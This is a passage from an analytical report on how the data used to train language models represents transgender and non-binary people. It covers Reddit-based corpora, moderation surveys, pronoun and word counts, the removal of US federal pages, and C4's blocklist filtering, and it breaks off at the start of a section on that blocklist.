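Reddit consists of tens of thousands of forums called subreddits, each devoted to a topic or a kind of discussion. Users post their own text, links to other sites or both, and other users comment underneath. Users' votes on posts and comments determine how prominently the site displays each one.

For WebText, OpenAI used only Reddit's votes and links. OpenWebText, the public imitation, uses the same method. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes it as a collection of all outbound links from Reddit with at least three upvotes. Nvidia trained its MegatronLM model partly on OpenWebText, and Microsoft used the same data for its T-NLG model, according to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), an influential critique of large language models.

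Reddit users choose this text but seldom write it. Pew Research Center's *Reddit news users more likely to be male, young and digital* (2016) examined posts from 2015 that drew comments about presidential candidates. Of these posts, 62% linked to another website, and a quarter of those links went to common image or video hosts. A little under half of the posts therefore linked to a page likely to contain much text.

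Developers have also trained models directly on Reddit's posts and comments. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, includes them. Reddit's users write this text themselves, so a shortage of transgender users would probably mean a shortage of text by transgender people.

Reddit licensed this text to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI that May, and one early deal was reportedly worth about $60 million a year. The companies have not published the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the text is used for pretraining and how much for other purposes, such as search.

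In June 2025 Reddit also sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, over unlicensed use of its content. As Fortune (2025) reported, Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots collected the comments of millions of users after Reddit had asked it to stop, and that Anthropic trained on users' personal data without their consent. Anthropic disputes the claims. It moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to a California state court on 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). The judge found that federal copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims, because they concern matters such as breach of contract, trespass on Reddit's servers and promises of privacy to its users.

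The ruling decided which court would hear the case, not whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects that the ruling could encourage similar suits in state courts, because many developers gathered their training data by scraping online posts. Such suits could change which companies may use Reddit's comments and how much they pay for them.

### What the polls measure

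The most widely cited figures on who uses Reddit are a decade old. Bender and colleagues relied on a 2016 Pew survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Only 4% of American adults used Reddit at the time.

The site has since become far more popular. Gottfried and Park (2025) found in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* that 26% of adults used it, up from 18% in 2021. In Pew Research Center's newest survey, of 5,511 adults between January and June 2026, 27% of men and 23% of women used Reddit. Women slightly outnumber men among adults, so men would be about 53% of users. Pew has changed its survey methods since 2016 and advises caution in comparing old and new results, but the changes probably don't explain the whole drop in men's share from 67%.

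Men still outnumber women among some of Reddit's more engaged users. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) reports that 67% of the people who regularly get news on Reddit are men and 32% are women. Either 53% or 67% is a defensible guess for the share of men among the people who selected the links in WebText or wrote the comments in Dolma.

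A small minority probably writes most of the text. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016) analysed three months of comments about presidential candidates, about 350,000 comments by roughly 100,000 people. Of these people, 60% wrote only one such comment, so the other 40% wrote about 290,000, or 83% of the total. A poll of users does not show whether transgender people are more or less common in this more active group.

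None of these polls counts transgender or non-binary users. Pew publishes separate results for men and women, and it weights its samples using two gender categories. A transgender man who answers "man" is counted with all other men. The shares of men and women among regular Reddit news users add up to 99%, and the remaining 1% could be rounding or people who skipped the question or gave another answer.

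Measuring the gap between men and women on a site does not replace counting its gender-diverse contributors. Wikipedia's editor surveys suggest that a site can have few women and still have many gender-diverse contributors.

Age offers a rough way to estimate how many transgender users Reddit should have. The table combines Pew's 2026 figures with approximate population shares and the Williams Institute's estimates by Herman and Flores, regrouped to fit Pew's age bands:

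| Age | Approximate share of US adults | Use Reddit | Identify as transgender (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 20% | 40% | 2.2% |
| 30 to 49 | 33% | 35% | 0.65% |
| 50 to 64 | 24% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 6% | 0.3% |

If transgender people are as likely to use Reddit as others of their age, they make up about 1.1% of its adult American users, compared with 0.8% of all American adults. The estimate leaves out users outside the United States and teenagers, who are more likely than adults to identify as transgender. It would be too low if pseudonyms make Reddit especially appealing to transgender people, and too high if hostility keeps them away.

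Even if Pew's survey had asked respondents whether they were transgender, it included too few Reddit users to show whether transgender people are underrepresented on the site. About 1,400 of the 5,511 respondents used Reddit, and 1.1% of them would be 15 people. In a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 1.6%.

### The argument in *Stochastic Parrots*

Bender and colleagues argue that an enormous corpus can still leave out marginal groups, because their share shrinks at every stage, from who goes online and who stays on a site to whose text is collected and whose survives the filters. These losses would compound. If each of the four stages kept only 80% as much of a small group's text as of everyone else's, the group's final share would be about 41% (0.8⁴) of what it would otherwise have been.

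Bender and colleagues point out that internet users are disproportionately young and from richer countries, and they add Pew's figures for Reddit and the low share of women among Wikipedia's editors. Youth is odd evidence for the absence of gender minorities, because young Americans are several times as likely as older ones to identify as transgender. The age figures suggest that transgender people are slightly overrepresented among users in the United States. The argument for underrepresentation is stronger worldwide, because a transgender person in a country with little internet access is unlikely to appear in an English-language corpus.

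Bender and colleagues argue that sites such as Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia are formally open to everyone but treat some people badly enough to silence them. They cite an ethnography by Jones, who documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left the senders' accounts active. Jones included transgender people among the groups harassed there. Bender and colleagues infer a feedback loop in which the people who feel welcome keep adding text and make the site suit them better, which drives more of the others away.

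This account of how a group could disappear from a site is plausible, but the cases come from Twitter, and Reddit leaves much of its moderation to volunteers in each forum. The cases show that unfair suspensions happened, but not how often. Bender and colleagues give no count of transgender people who left either site or wrote less because of how it treated them.

Bender and colleagues argue that people who leave the big sites may set up their own forums, which crawlers are less likely to find when collecting text. Their example is a community of older bloggers who write about ageism. A crawler is less likely to reach their blogs than blogs with more incoming and outgoing links. The same could easily be true of a small transgender forum with its own web address, but this is an inference from the bloggers' case.

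On Reddit itself, the vote threshold excludes fewer links from small groups than the argument implies. A handful of members of r/FTM, a subreddit for transgender men, can give a link the required score of 3 even if nobody else on the site cares about it. Once a page has passed, further votes don't add more copies of it. A ranking that kept only the most popular links would exclude many more of the links these groups share.

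Downvotes can still keep a page out. If an essay by a transgender writer gets twelve upvotes and ten downvotes in a large general forum, its score is 2 and it misses the cutoff of 3, although three upvotes and no downvotes in r/FTM would have been enough. The essay could still get in through another post of the same link. Writing that no Reddit user linked to could not get in at all, and no published comparison shows how much of it was by gender minorities.

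Filtering, the last stage, needs separate evidence. Reddit also has some influence on filtering, because OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality filter partly on pages linked from the site.

Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views, among others, are more common in English training data than in the general population. They don't measure how common such views are in either. They cite a study of GPT-2's training data that found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from subreddits that Reddit had banned. The dataset contained about 8 million documents, so these are roughly 3.4% and 0.8% of the total. Users of banned subreddits therefore helped to select the text, but the text they selected was not necessarily hostile to gender minorities, since Reddit has banned subreddits for many reasons.

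### Removals that transgender users report

The idea that moderation falls more heavily on transgender people has better support, although most of it comes from platforms other than Reddit. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed 909 American adults through Prolific, a company that recruits paid survey participants. They recruited extra transgender and non-binary people, other LGBTQ people, ethnic minorities and conservatives. At least 151 respondents were transgender. The survey asked whether a social media site had taken down their content or their account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with".

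| Respondents | Content taken down | Account taken down |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

The gap between transgender and cisgender people remained when the researchers adjusted for race, age, education, income, sexual orientation and politics. Transgender respondents had 3.2 times the odds of losing content (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.1) and 4.0 times the odds of losing an account (2.1 to 7.6).

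The result differs for non-binary people. The analysis treated being non-binary as a separate characteristic from being transgender. It had no clear effect on the odds of losing content, but it lowered the odds of losing an account to 0.35 times those of men. For someone who is both transgender and non-binary, the model gives odds of losing an account that are 4.01 × 0.35, or about 1.4, times those of a man who isn't transgender.

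A second survey asked people who had lost content or accounts to describe what had happened. Haimson and colleagues analysed 207 responses from people who were transgender, Black or conservative, including 66 from transgender people. Fourteen of the 66 (21%) described content that a site had removed as "adult" even though it seemed to follow the site's rules. Ten of the 66 had posted criticism or insults aimed at a dominant group, such as men or white people. Fourteen of the 70 conservatives had posted clear misinformation, compared with two of the transgender respondents, and seven had posted hate speech, compared with one of the transgender respondents.

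These classifications depend partly on the judgement of the researchers, who couldn't see the posts and instead compared respondents' descriptions of them with the sites' rules. All four researchers say they are politically liberal, and a conservative reader might reasonably ask whether a politically mixed team would sort the answers the same way. The percentages in the table aren't affected by that sorting, but they do depend on respondents' memories and how readily they disagree with a moderator.

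The study contains little about Reddit. Of 200 respondents to the second survey who named the sites that had removed their content, 94 named Facebook, 38 Twitter, 37 Instagram and 15 Reddit. The paper doesn't report how many of those 15 were transgender, Black or conservative.

Some of the removed content was also not text. One respondent had posted a selfie on Tumblr with their chest taped, and another had shared a link on Facebook to a blog with photos of surgical results. *Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals* (Hindi, 2024) reports on later research into a similar case, in which Instagram removed two posts that showed transgender users without shirts. Such removals may hurt the people who posted the pictures, but they take little or nothing out of a text corpus. Another respondent said Tumblr had removed a post about being gay as "adult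 content", which is closer to the kind of loss that matters here.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how much writing was removed. If moderators removed 2% of transgender users' text and 1% of everyone else's, the removal rate would be twice as high for transgender users, but their share of the remaining text would fall by only about 1%, because 0.98 ÷ 0.99 is about 0.99. Deleting occasional posts can hardly cause a large shortage. Deleting accounts or discouraging people from writing at all could, but the survey didn't measure how much people wrote afterwards.

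### Moderators, votes and bans

On Reddit, the person who creates a subreddit appoints its moderators, who can delete posts, ban users and set the rules. Moderators of a forum for transgender people can delete insults that moderators of a general forum would leave up, and moderators of a hostile forum can delete every reply from a transgender user.

Votes have a similar effect. A comment that calls a transgender woman a man may sink to the bottom of the page in one subreddit and rise to the top in another. Reddit may hide heavily downvoted comments, depending on the reader's settings, but they stay on the site, so a developer who copies all comments still gets them. A developer who requires a minimum score excludes them, and that score reflects the opinions of the subreddit's readers.

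Outsiders find it hard to measure what moderators remove. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022), in *(In)visible moderation*, observed r/FTM and two categories of the streaming site Twitch to study how visible moderation is. According to a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information, its visibility depends on the platform's tools and on whether moderators choose to show their work. A researcher who downloads a forum afterwards often can't tell how much hostile text, or how much text by transgender people, the moderators deleted.

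Reddit's staff can close an entire forum. In June 2020 the company tightened its rule against hate and banned about 2,000 subreddits, most of them inactive. They included r/The_Donald, its largest forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/GenderCritical, where feminists who rejected the idea that transgender women are women discussed the subject at length. Reddit can also ban individual members. One of Haimson and colleagues' respondents lost his account after taking part in a community where, by his account, people said hateful things.

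Closing a forum like r/GenderCritical can lower one measure of representation while raising others. Its members wrote about transgender people constantly, so a copy of Reddit made after the ban will contain fewer mentions of them. The share of text written by transgender people will rise slightly if few of them wrote there, and the remaining descriptions will probably be closer to how transgender people describe themselves. A researcher who only counted the word "transgender" before and after the ban could wrongly conclude that representation had declined.

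Rules against hate can also remove text by gender minorities. One transgender respondent to Haimson and colleagues' survey had content removed because of a slur they had used for themselves. A moderator who doesn't know who wrote the word, or in which community, may treat it as an attack.

A ban also does not remove existing copies. OpenAI had finished training GPT-2 more than a year before the June 2020 bans, so the bans could not remove any pages that users of those forums had helped to select for its training data. Comments from banned forums survive in research archives, and HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, was trained on them.

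## What did publishing leave out, and how rare are the words today?

Long before voting and moderation filtered online posts, courts, editors and publishers narrowed the written record, and old books and newspapers carry their choices into training data. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, state that historical discrimination has left accounts of non-binary people largely missing from recorded text, or negative. They don't count older publications. Their closest evidence is a comment in their survey of 19 non-binary people that mentions books from a time when little gender non-conforming content got published. Historians have documented the pressures on such writing, but nobody seems to have estimated how much text those pressures prevented.

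### Print before the web

In the United States, the Comstock Act of 1873 made it a crime to mail obscene material. Virginia Prince, who founded *Transvestia*, a magazine for cross-dressers, in 1960, pleaded guilty the following year over explicit letters she had mailed, but the magazine survived. In 1958 the Supreme Court had overturned a postal ban on *ONE*, a gay magazine, which made it harder to treat a publication as obscene because of its subject alone. That case was about sexual orientation, but it probably helped Prince too.

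Many cities also made it an offence to appear in public in the clothes of the other sex. San Francisco had such a law from 1863 to 1974, and Clare Sears's *Arresting Dress* (2015) describes similar laws in dozens of American cities. These laws didn't regulate publishing, so any effect on it was indirect. A person who risked arrest had a good reason not to publish a memoir under their own name. The arrests also increased what other people wrote about those arrested, in court records and newspaper items.

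Newspapers covered transgender people, but often as criminals or curiosities. The New York *Daily News* reported Christine Jorgensen's transition on 1 December 1952 under the headline "Ex-GI Becomes Blonde Beauty", and other papers followed the story for months. Emily Skidmore's *True Sex* (2017) is a history of people who were assigned female at birth and lived as men around 1900. It found that local papers could be fairly tolerant of residents whom the national press sensationalised.

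Much of the remaining text came from doctors. Richard von Krafft-Ebing's *Psychopathia Sexualis* (1886) set a pattern of presenting gender minorities in case histories written by someone else. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual listed "transsexualism" in 1980, replaced it with "gender identity disorder" in 1994 and changed that to "gender dysphoria" in 2013. Medical papers keep the vocabulary of their time, so training data that includes papers from every period mixes older and newer terms.

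The Library of Congress, whose subject headings most American libraries use, did not add "Transgender people" until 2007. Before then, cataloguers put books about transgender people under headings such as "Transsexuals" and "Transvestites". The older headings made some books hard to find, but there is little reason to think they kept books out of training data, because mass digitisation projects scanned whole shelves and a book's subject heading does not affect its text.

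### Singular "they" in the style guides

English speakers have used "they" for one unspecified person since the fourteenth century. Grammarians began to condemn this use in the eighteenth, and most publishers' style guides still advised against it in the early 2010s. A copy editor who followed that advice would have changed "they" to "he", "she" or "he or she", or reworded the sentence to avoid it. When the sentence is about a non-binary person who goes by "they", changing the pronoun to "he" or "she" misgenders them, and rewording the sentence removes their pronoun from the text.

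The main American guides changed within about four years:

| Date | Guide | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | *The Washington Post* | Allowed singular "they", including for people who identify as neither male nor female |
| March 2017 | Associated Press | Allowed it in limited cases, but preferred rewording |
| September 2017 | *The Chicago Manual of Style*, 17th edition | Accepted it for a person who uses it, but not generally in formal writing |
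| September 2019 | Merriam-Webster's dictionary | Added a sense for one non-binary person |
| October 2019 | American Psychological Association, 7th edition | Endorsed it, both for people who use it and for an unspecified person |

The Associated Press's advice mattered most for news. In 2017 the AP told reporters to use a non-binary person's name instead of a pronoun wherever possible. It has since become more willing to use "they", but it still avoids neopronouns, arguing that general readers wouldn't recognise them. Wikipedia's editors reached much the same position.

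These dates fall late in the period the best-known corpora cover. OpenAI collected WebText from links posted up to December 2017, and C4 comes from an April 2019 snapshot. Most edited prose in both therefore dates from when its publishers discouraged singular "they", though blogs and forum posts had no copy editor to enforce the rule.

### Old books in new corpora

Collections of public-domain books have few modern gender terms because the books are too old. As of 2026, American copyright has expired on books published through 1930. The earliest known use of "transgender" is from 1965, and "non-binary" as a description of gender is more recent still. A digitised public-domain library will have neither word in this sense, except in modern introductions and scanning errors. It may well contain books by people who would call themselves transgender today, but searching for the word won't find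 them, and historians disagree about whether to apply the word to people who never knew it.

Adding old books to a large corpus only slightly lowers the frequency of modern words. In 2025 Harvard released Institutional Books, a collection of nearly a million public-domain volumes with 242 billion tokens. Mixing all of it into a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would make "transgender" about 2.4% less frequent. The effect could be larger where books have more weight. Books made up 16% of GPT-3's training mix. If half of that text had predated 1965, a share chosen only for illustration, the word would have been about 8% less frequent than if all the books had used it as often as the rest of the mix.

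Old books matter less for diluting other text than for adding a great many sentences in which everyone is "he" or "she" and "he" stands for people in general. It is unknown how much this affects a model also trained on billions of recent web pages.

### Counting pronouns

Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in a March 2021 copy of English Wikipedia that contained 4.5 billion tokens. *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how language models handle pronouns, gives similar counts for OpenWebText, C4 and the Pile, an open collection of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code.

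| Corpus | he | she | they | xe | ze | "he" per "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 15 million | 4.8 million | 4.9 million | 4,500 | 7,400 | 3,300 |
| OpenWebText | 15.8 million | 5.5 million | 13.5 million | 2,300 | 3,300 | 6,900 |
| The Pile | 161.9 million | 68.0 million | 180.4 million | 133,400 | 177,200 | 1,200 |
| C4 | 552.7 million | 348.0 million | 769.3 million | 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 220 |

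The figures in *MISGENDERED* are almost certainly counts of words, although the caption describes them as numbers of documents. The figure for "he" in C4 is 552.7 million, but C4 contains only 365 million documents, according to *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024).

The neopronoun columns count every word spelled like a neopronoun, so they don't measure how often neopronouns are used. Dev and colleagues checked examples and found that "xe" in Wikipedia is mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" is mostly a Polish word. "Ey" appears in a passage about Faroese diphthongs, and "zir" in the name of a village. *MISGENDERED* gives an example from C4 in which "co" is the abbreviation for Colorado in a sign company's address list.

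Differences between corpora also suggest that many hits for these words are not pronouns. Relative to corpus size, "xe" is about 55 times as common in C4 as in OpenWebText, and people who go by "xe" are unlikely to be that much more common on the pages in C4. C4 also has 2.1 million hits for "thon", a pronoun that an American lawyer and composer coined in the nineteenth century. Hardly anyone uses the pronoun now, but "thon" is also the French word for tuna.

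*AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters affect English web text, gives a better estimate. Its dataset holds 10.3 million "about" pages, on which people and organisations describe themselves. The study estimates that only about 21 of them, or one in 490,000, use neopronouns as pronouns. The most frequent set, xe/xem/xyr, accounted for eight pages. To make the estimate, the researchers searched for pages that used at least two different forms from one set, such as "xe" and "xem", and used that set more often than the common pronouns. They then read a sample of the matches for each set.

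That is probably an undercount, as *AboutMe* acknowledges, because the researchers could check whether the pages they found were correct but not how many they had missed. They also excluded pronoun sets such as it/its and kit/kits because these produced too many false matches. People who describe themselves in the first person write "I", whatever pronouns others use for them. The true number could be many times 21, but it would still be very small.

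Informal writing has more neopronouns, but many of them occur in arguments about neopronouns. *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (2022) describes a search of 127 million lines of Reddit threads from 2010 to 2021 for unfamiliar words ending in "self" or "selves". This method can find pronouns that nobody thought to list. Many of the matches were false, such as "non-self", a Buddhist concept, and "tomyself", a typo. Where the search did find pronouns built from nouns, people were often discussing the pronouns themselves. Some said they would like to use one, and others refused to accept them. A model trained on such threads learns that neopronouns are controversial but, as with Wikipedia's articles, gets few examples of their ordinary use.

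### The trouble with "they"

"They" is about as common as "she" in Wikipedia, but most of its uses are plural. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) distinguishes plural "they" from two singular uses. Generic "they" refers to nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Specific "they" refers to one individual. Plural "they" is by far the most common of the three in the paper's natural samples. Even a count of specific "they" would overstate how often people write about non-binary people, because it includes uses such as "our lawyer and their trainees", where the reader doesn't know the lawyer's gender.

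Language models can now sort these uses well enough to make a count feasible. Hartmann had people and models classify 174 Reddit comments, with the three uses in roughly equal numbers. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right, while a majority vote of the human annotators got 86.2%. But specific "they" was the model's weakest category, and Hartmann had left out the truly ambiguous cases.

Rarity would also mean that even a low error rate makes many of the hits wrong, as it does in guessing authors' gender. If one "they" in 100 is specific and a model wrongly labels 1% of the others as specific, about half of its hits will be wrong. Kimi K3 made no mistakes on plural "they", but the test had only about sixty examples, too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. Nobody seems to have run such a classifier over a pretraining corpus yet.

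Pronoun counts also miss many of the people they are supposed to represent. The Gender Census (2024), an annual online survey, asked 48,645 people whose gender doesn't fit neatly into male or female which pronouns they wanted others to use, and let them choose several. "They" was acceptable to 75.5%, "he" to 42.0% and "she" to 36.0%, while 20.3% chose "it" and 13.9% wanted no pronouns. No set like xe or ze reached the top five. The respondents volunteered, so the exact shares may be off, but much text about non-binary people evidently contains only "he" or "she". So does nearly all text about transgender men and women, and pronoun counts can't be used to detect when a writer has misgendered them.

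Dutch, where gender-neutral pronouns are newer, offers a small comparison. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) examined SoNaR-1, a corpus of a million tokens from magazines, websites, legal texts and other sources, and found about 17,000 third-person singular pronouns, none of them gender-neutral. The word *hen*, which some non-binary Dutch speakers use, occurs 290 times, always as the plural "them". SoNaR-1 is a research corpus, far too small for pretraining, and a single profile of a non-binary person would have changed the result.

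### How common is "transgender"?

The word "transgender" is much easier to count, since it has essentially one meaning. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in language models, reports the share of documents that contain it and other words from a list of demographic terms:

| Word | Common Crawl | OpenWebText2 | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| female | 3.49% | 2.69% | 3.75% |
| male | 2.70% | 2.24% | 2.50% |
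| trans | 0.34% | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| transgender | 0.30% | 0.54% | 0.12% |
| queer | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| masculine | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.23% |

Meta's figures for the training data of its Llama 2 model are close to those in the Common Crawl column. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 5.91% of documents contained at least one word from a list of gender and sex terms, and that 4.2% of those, or about 0.25% of all documents, contained "transgender".

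*ROBBIE* concludes that terms for gender and sex minorities are underrepresented. Its counts support only the weaker claim that these words are less common than "male" and "female". "Male" appears in only nine times as many Common Crawl documents as "transgender", but that doesn't show that "transgender" is overrepresented, since writers seldom say that a man is male. "Transgender" is also more common than "masculine" in Common Crawl, so it's hard to call the word rare. At the Common Crawl rate, a crawl the size of C4 would have about 1.1 million documents containing "transgender".

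"Transgender" is most common in OpenWebText2, a later relative of OpenWebText that also consists of pages linked from Reddit. A likely reason is that Reddit users share a lot of news and political commentary. If so, the extra documents containing the word are disproportionately about disputes over transgender people. Document length is a less likely reason. Pages linked from Reddit tend to be longer than those in an ordinary crawl, which gives them more chances to contain any given word, but length can't be the whole explanation because "female" and "male" are less common in OpenWebText2 than in Common Crawl. Wikipedia has the lowest rate of the three, as expected of an encyclopedia that covers many topics unrelated to gender.

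Words for non-binary people are far scarcer. An appendix to Dev and colleagues' paper lists frequencies from wordfreq, a software library that combines several large collections of text. It gives "transgender" a frequency of about 8 per million words and "nonbinary" 0.2, the same as "cisgender". The list has no separate entry for the hyphenated spelling, so 0.2 is too low for the term as a whole. The appendix is also inconsistent on "xe" and "ze", with figures in its text about ten times as high as those in its table. The table lists "two-spirit", a term some Indigenous North Americans use, as seven times as common as "transgender", but the library probably estimated that figure from the separate words "two" and "spirit".

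Better counts should be easy to get. Elazar and colleagues built a tool that searches and counts words in ten open corpora, including C4, the Pile and the 2.7-trillion-token mC4-en. A similar search engine, infini-gram, covers trillions of tokens. Nobody seems to have published a count of gender-minority terms from either tool. Anyone who makes one will have to account for duplicates, because one widely copied article could raise the count for a rare word considerably. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training data, are duplicates.

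### The company the words keep

Dev and colleagues also examined what a computer could learn about these words from Wikipedia. They used GloVe, a 2014 method that turns each word into a list of numbers, in this case 50, based on which other words occur near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a word's nearest neighbours, meaning the words with the most similar numbers, give a rough idea of what GloVe has learned about its meaning.

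In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "he" were "his", "man" and "himself", and those of "she" were "her", "woman" and "herself". For "xe" they were "xa", "gtx", "xf", "tl" and "py", and for "ze" they included "ya", "zo" and "lvovic". GloVe had learned nothing about either word as a pronoun, which makes sense because Wikipedia hardly ever uses them that way.

The results for nouns are more troubling but harder to interpret. Dev and colleagues report "good" and "great" among the words closest to "man", and "good" and "loving" for "woman". For "transman" they list "dishonest" and "careless", and for "transwoman" "unkind" and "arrogant". A broader test compared how strongly words for binary and non-binary genders are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The score was 0.916, where zero would mean no difference.

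Dev and colleagues take this as evidence of negative associations in the text, but some of it may be noise. "Trans man" is normally two words on Wikipedia, and GloVe treats them separately, so biographies of transgender men contribute little to the numbers for "transman". Those numbers come from the few passages that use the one-word spelling, and the researchers kept any word that occurred at least five times. The occupation scores fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical surroundings, "doctor" scored 0.81 with "man" and 0.79 with "woman", but −0.06 with "transman" and 0.04 with "nonbinary". The score for "transman" is near zero because GloVe had hardly connected the word to anything, not because it had learned that transgender men are unlikely to be doctors.

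Someone could test whether scarcity, rather than hostility, explains the association by deleting all but a handful of the occurrences of an ordinary word, such as "plumber", and checking which words end up near it. If "plumber" also landed near "dishonest", that would suggest scarcity can produce such an association without any hostility to transgender people in Wikipedia's text.

### Where gender minorities write a great deal

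Gender minorities are overrepresented on some large sites. Archive of Our Own, or AO3, is a non-profit library of fan fiction, which consists of new stories by amateurs about existing characters. Rouse and Stanfill surveyed 5,000 adult users in early 2022 for *Fan Demographics on Archive of Our Own* and found that 13.4% were non-binary and 8.9% gave a transgender identity. Including smaller groups such as agender and genderfluid people, 40.8% were not cisgender.

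Among American respondents the figure was 34.5%, which Rouse and Stanfill describe as more than 55 times the share in the general population. That multiple is too high, because it compares a young group with Americans of all ages. By Herman and Flores's estimates, about 1.7% of Americans of the respondents' ages would be transgender, which lowers the multiple to about 20. The survey's category is also broader than the one in the population estimates, but the difference is still very large.

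A larger survey in January 2024 drew 16,131 valid responses. Using its data, the online magazine The Pudding (2024) reports that 25% of AO3's authors are transgender and 22% are non-binary, with some authors in both groups. Neither survey had a random sample. Rouse and Stanfill recruited on Twitter, Reddit and Tumblr. According to the AO3 Demographics Survey's *Sampling & Limitations*, the 2024 questionnaire spread by word of mouth, probably mostly on Tumblr, and its respondents should not be treated as representative. Even if transgender authors had been five times as likely as others to respond, they would still make up about 6% of AO3's authors.

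Gender minorities are more common among AO3's authors than among its characters. Most stories there are about characters from popular films, books and television, and romances between two men are the most popular kind. A researcher who searched the site for "transgender" would miss most of what its transgender authors have written.

It is unclear how much of AO3 has reached training data. Its public stories were open to Common Crawl until December 2022, when the organisation behind the site began asking the crawler not to collect them, so earlier snapshots may contain them. In 2025 someone uploaded about 12.6 million AO3 works to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which disabled access after a copyright complaint. Training on AO3 is the most obvious way to increase the share of text by gender minorities, but many writers on the site strongly object to having their stories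 used for AI.

Community wikis are rich in the relevant language but small. The Nonbinary Wiki is a volunteer-written site about non-binary people and terms. Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023) collected 500 profiles from it for *I'm fully who I am* and found 289 suitable for building test sentences for language models. They also found 52 gender labels and 1,520 names. Field and colleagues had found only 200 biographies of living non-binary people on English Wikipedia in 2020, though the two collections used different criteria.

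Dev and colleagues used the same wiki because Wikipedia had too few sentences with singular "they". They note that the wiki's text is mostly short biographies with little variety in sentence structure and that Western cultures dominate it. The wiki is also small. If its 500 profiles averaged 1,000 words, they would total half a million words, about 0.01% of English Wikipedia. Crawlers may well have collected the site, but so little text would hardly change any of the counts above.

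### Pages that the US government removed

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to recognise only two sexes and to remove statements that promote "gender ideology". Nine days later the government's personnel office gave agencies until 31 January to take down web pages containing such statements. *The New York Times* counted more than 8,000 pages missing from over a dozen federal websites by 2 February. The missing pages covered many subjects besides gender, including vaccines and crime. Later in February the National Park Service deleted the word "transgender" from its pages on the Stonewall National Monument, which commemorates a 1969 uprising in which transgender people took part.

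On 11 February a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that doctors relied on. Some of the restored pages had a notice at the top that rejected "gender ideology" and called any information promoting it inaccurate. A crawler now collects the original medical information on these pages together with the government's statement that it is wrong. A word count would show no loss, or a small gain because the notice adds words.

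No published study seems to have measured how the deletions affected any training corpus, and the direct effect is probably small. Even if all 8,000 deleted pages had used the word "transgender", they would have been less than 1% of the roughly 1.1 million documents that would contain it in a crawl the size of C4. Many of the deleted pages are still in older Common Crawl snapshots and in archives that volunteers and libraries made at the time. A developer who trains on several years of snapshots will still get those pages, unlike one who uses only recent crawls.

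Each of the pages may matter more than a typical web page with the same word in it, because developers often favour text that looks authoritative and a health agency's guidance is more informative. The lasting loss could be the text that agencies no longer write. With fewer federal surveys asking about gender identity, agencies will publish fewer reports on it, and fewer news stories and encyclopedia entries will cite them.

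## Do lists of banned words remove text about gender minorities?

Developers delete far more web pages from their training data than the US government deleted in 2025. One of their tools is a blocklist, a list of words used to discard any document that contains one of them. The best-documented case is C4, Google's filtered copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, because researchers have rebuilt it both with and without its blocklist. The blocklist removed a larger share of documents containing "trans" or "transgender" than of documents overall. That share was larger than the share for documents containing "women" but smaller than the share for documents containing "female".

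### How Google built C4

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, describe how they made C4 to train a language model called T5. Common Crawl produces about 20 terabytes of text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. The paper's cleaning rules begin as follows:

1. Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
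2. Discard pages with fewer than five sentences and lines with fewer than three words.
3. Remove any page that contains any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

The remaining rules deal with placeholder text, computer code, repeated passages and pages in other languages. Only the third rule is meant to remove offensive content.

Engineers at Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock photographs, wrote the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations, according to the company's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. The document gives the test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and says the choices are subjective. That test suits a search box, where users can still type "nipple" if they want a picture of one, but in C4 the same entry deletes a guide to breastfeeding that contains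 the word.

Google's engineers knew the list was crude. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023), Orr reports an interview in which one of C4's creators called the filtering "bone-headed". None of the nine engineers on the team was responsible for the dataset. They didn't want to decide what counted as good web content, and Google would not have let them publish their own exclusion list, so a ready-made public list was "the best bad option". The creator described the loss of text about marginalised groups as "somewhat expected but not intended".

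### What is on the list

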